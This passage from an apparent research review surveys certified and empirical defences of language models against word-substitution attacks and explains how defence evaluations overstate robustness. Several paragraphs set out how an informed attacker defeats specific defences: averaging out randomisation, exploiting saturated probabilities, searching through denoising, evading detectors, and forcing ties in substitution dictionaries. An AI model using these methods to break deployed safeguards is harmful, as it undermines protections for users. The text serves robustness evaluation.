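Certified defences for language models mostly use randomised smoothing, since interval bounds are too loose for deep networks. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses smoothing because the method works with any model, and derives a bound that closely resembles SAFER's. It also describes earlier certificates based on randomly deleting tokens, which cover text an attacker adds to a prompt but not synonyms that replace existing words.

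*CluCERT* (December 2025) targets synonym substitution more directly. Random masking can destroy a prompt's meaning and grammar, so *CluCERT* filters the randomly altered prompts by clustering them and computes the certificate on the filtered input. Such a guarantee extends to the user's own prompt only if the analysis also accounts for edits that change what the filter keeps.

Smoothing needs a fixed set of answers to vote on. Multiple-choice questions already have one, but for free text the developer must first sort the replies into classes, such as correct and incorrect. The number of model calls is another obstacle. Certifying one instruction on each of the 872 SST-2 sentences, with 1,000 random copies per sentence, would take 872,000 calls.

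### Testing with an informed attacker

FreeLB performed very differently in the two 2025 comparisons. It scored 88.4 on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had already edited, but its accuracy on SST-2 was 8.6% when TextFooler attacked the defended model directly. The datasets and measures differ, so the gap isn't exact, but it is very large, probably because a direct attack searches for edits that work on the defended model. The strong results for reversing substitutions also come from texts edited in advance, so they could fall sharply in a direct attack.

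Even a direct attack can overstate robustness if the defence interferes with the acceptance test. For example, a defence that replaces a few words at random before every model call adds noise that can stall the search. The attack success rate then falls, although the same edits may be as damaging on average as before. A tester who knows about the defence averages the loss over repeated calls to reduce the noise.

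Hiding the probabilities also stalls an ordinary greedy search, but the success of label-only attacks such as TextHacker shows that this isn't much protection.

Extreme confidence can also hide the effect of an edit, as it may have in the search against the text detector. Wang and Lin discuss earlier work in which overconfident models seemed robust only because their probabilities barely responded to edits. They present temperature training as a remedy, but it could cause the same problem if the model divides its scores by 10 during training but not during the attack.

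Suppose that, with the division by temperature, an edit lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.91 to 0.86, so the log-odds fall from 2.3 to 1.8. Without the division, the log-odds fall from 23 to 18, and both probabilities round to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit number format. TextFooler would then detect no improvement and reject the edit. Wang and Lin ran the attacks with default settings and don't say which temperature applied, so part of TTSO's large gain may come from a stalled search. Repeating the attack on the log-odds would show whether it does.

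The attacker also has to search against the whole defended system. Against self-denoising, the attacker must pass each edited instruction through the rewriting step and keep only the edits that still do damage afterwards. Agrawal and colleagues describe no such search. Against a detector, the attacker can add the constraint that edits must not be flagged. Against the dictionary of Enhos and colleagues, the attacker could avoid every listed substitution. The attacker could instead insert listed words into a correctly classified review to force a tie, which makes the defence reverse the right answer.

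A label-only attack is a useful check on all of these results. If it succeeds more often than a score-based search with the same candidates and a similar query budget, the scores were probably a poor guide for the search. Texts that fooled the undefended model are another check, since a proper search on the defended model should succeed at least as often as reusing them. Against a certified defence, no search limited to the assumed substitution list can succeed, apart from the small error rate that smoothing allows, so an informed attacker's best option is to try words outside the list.
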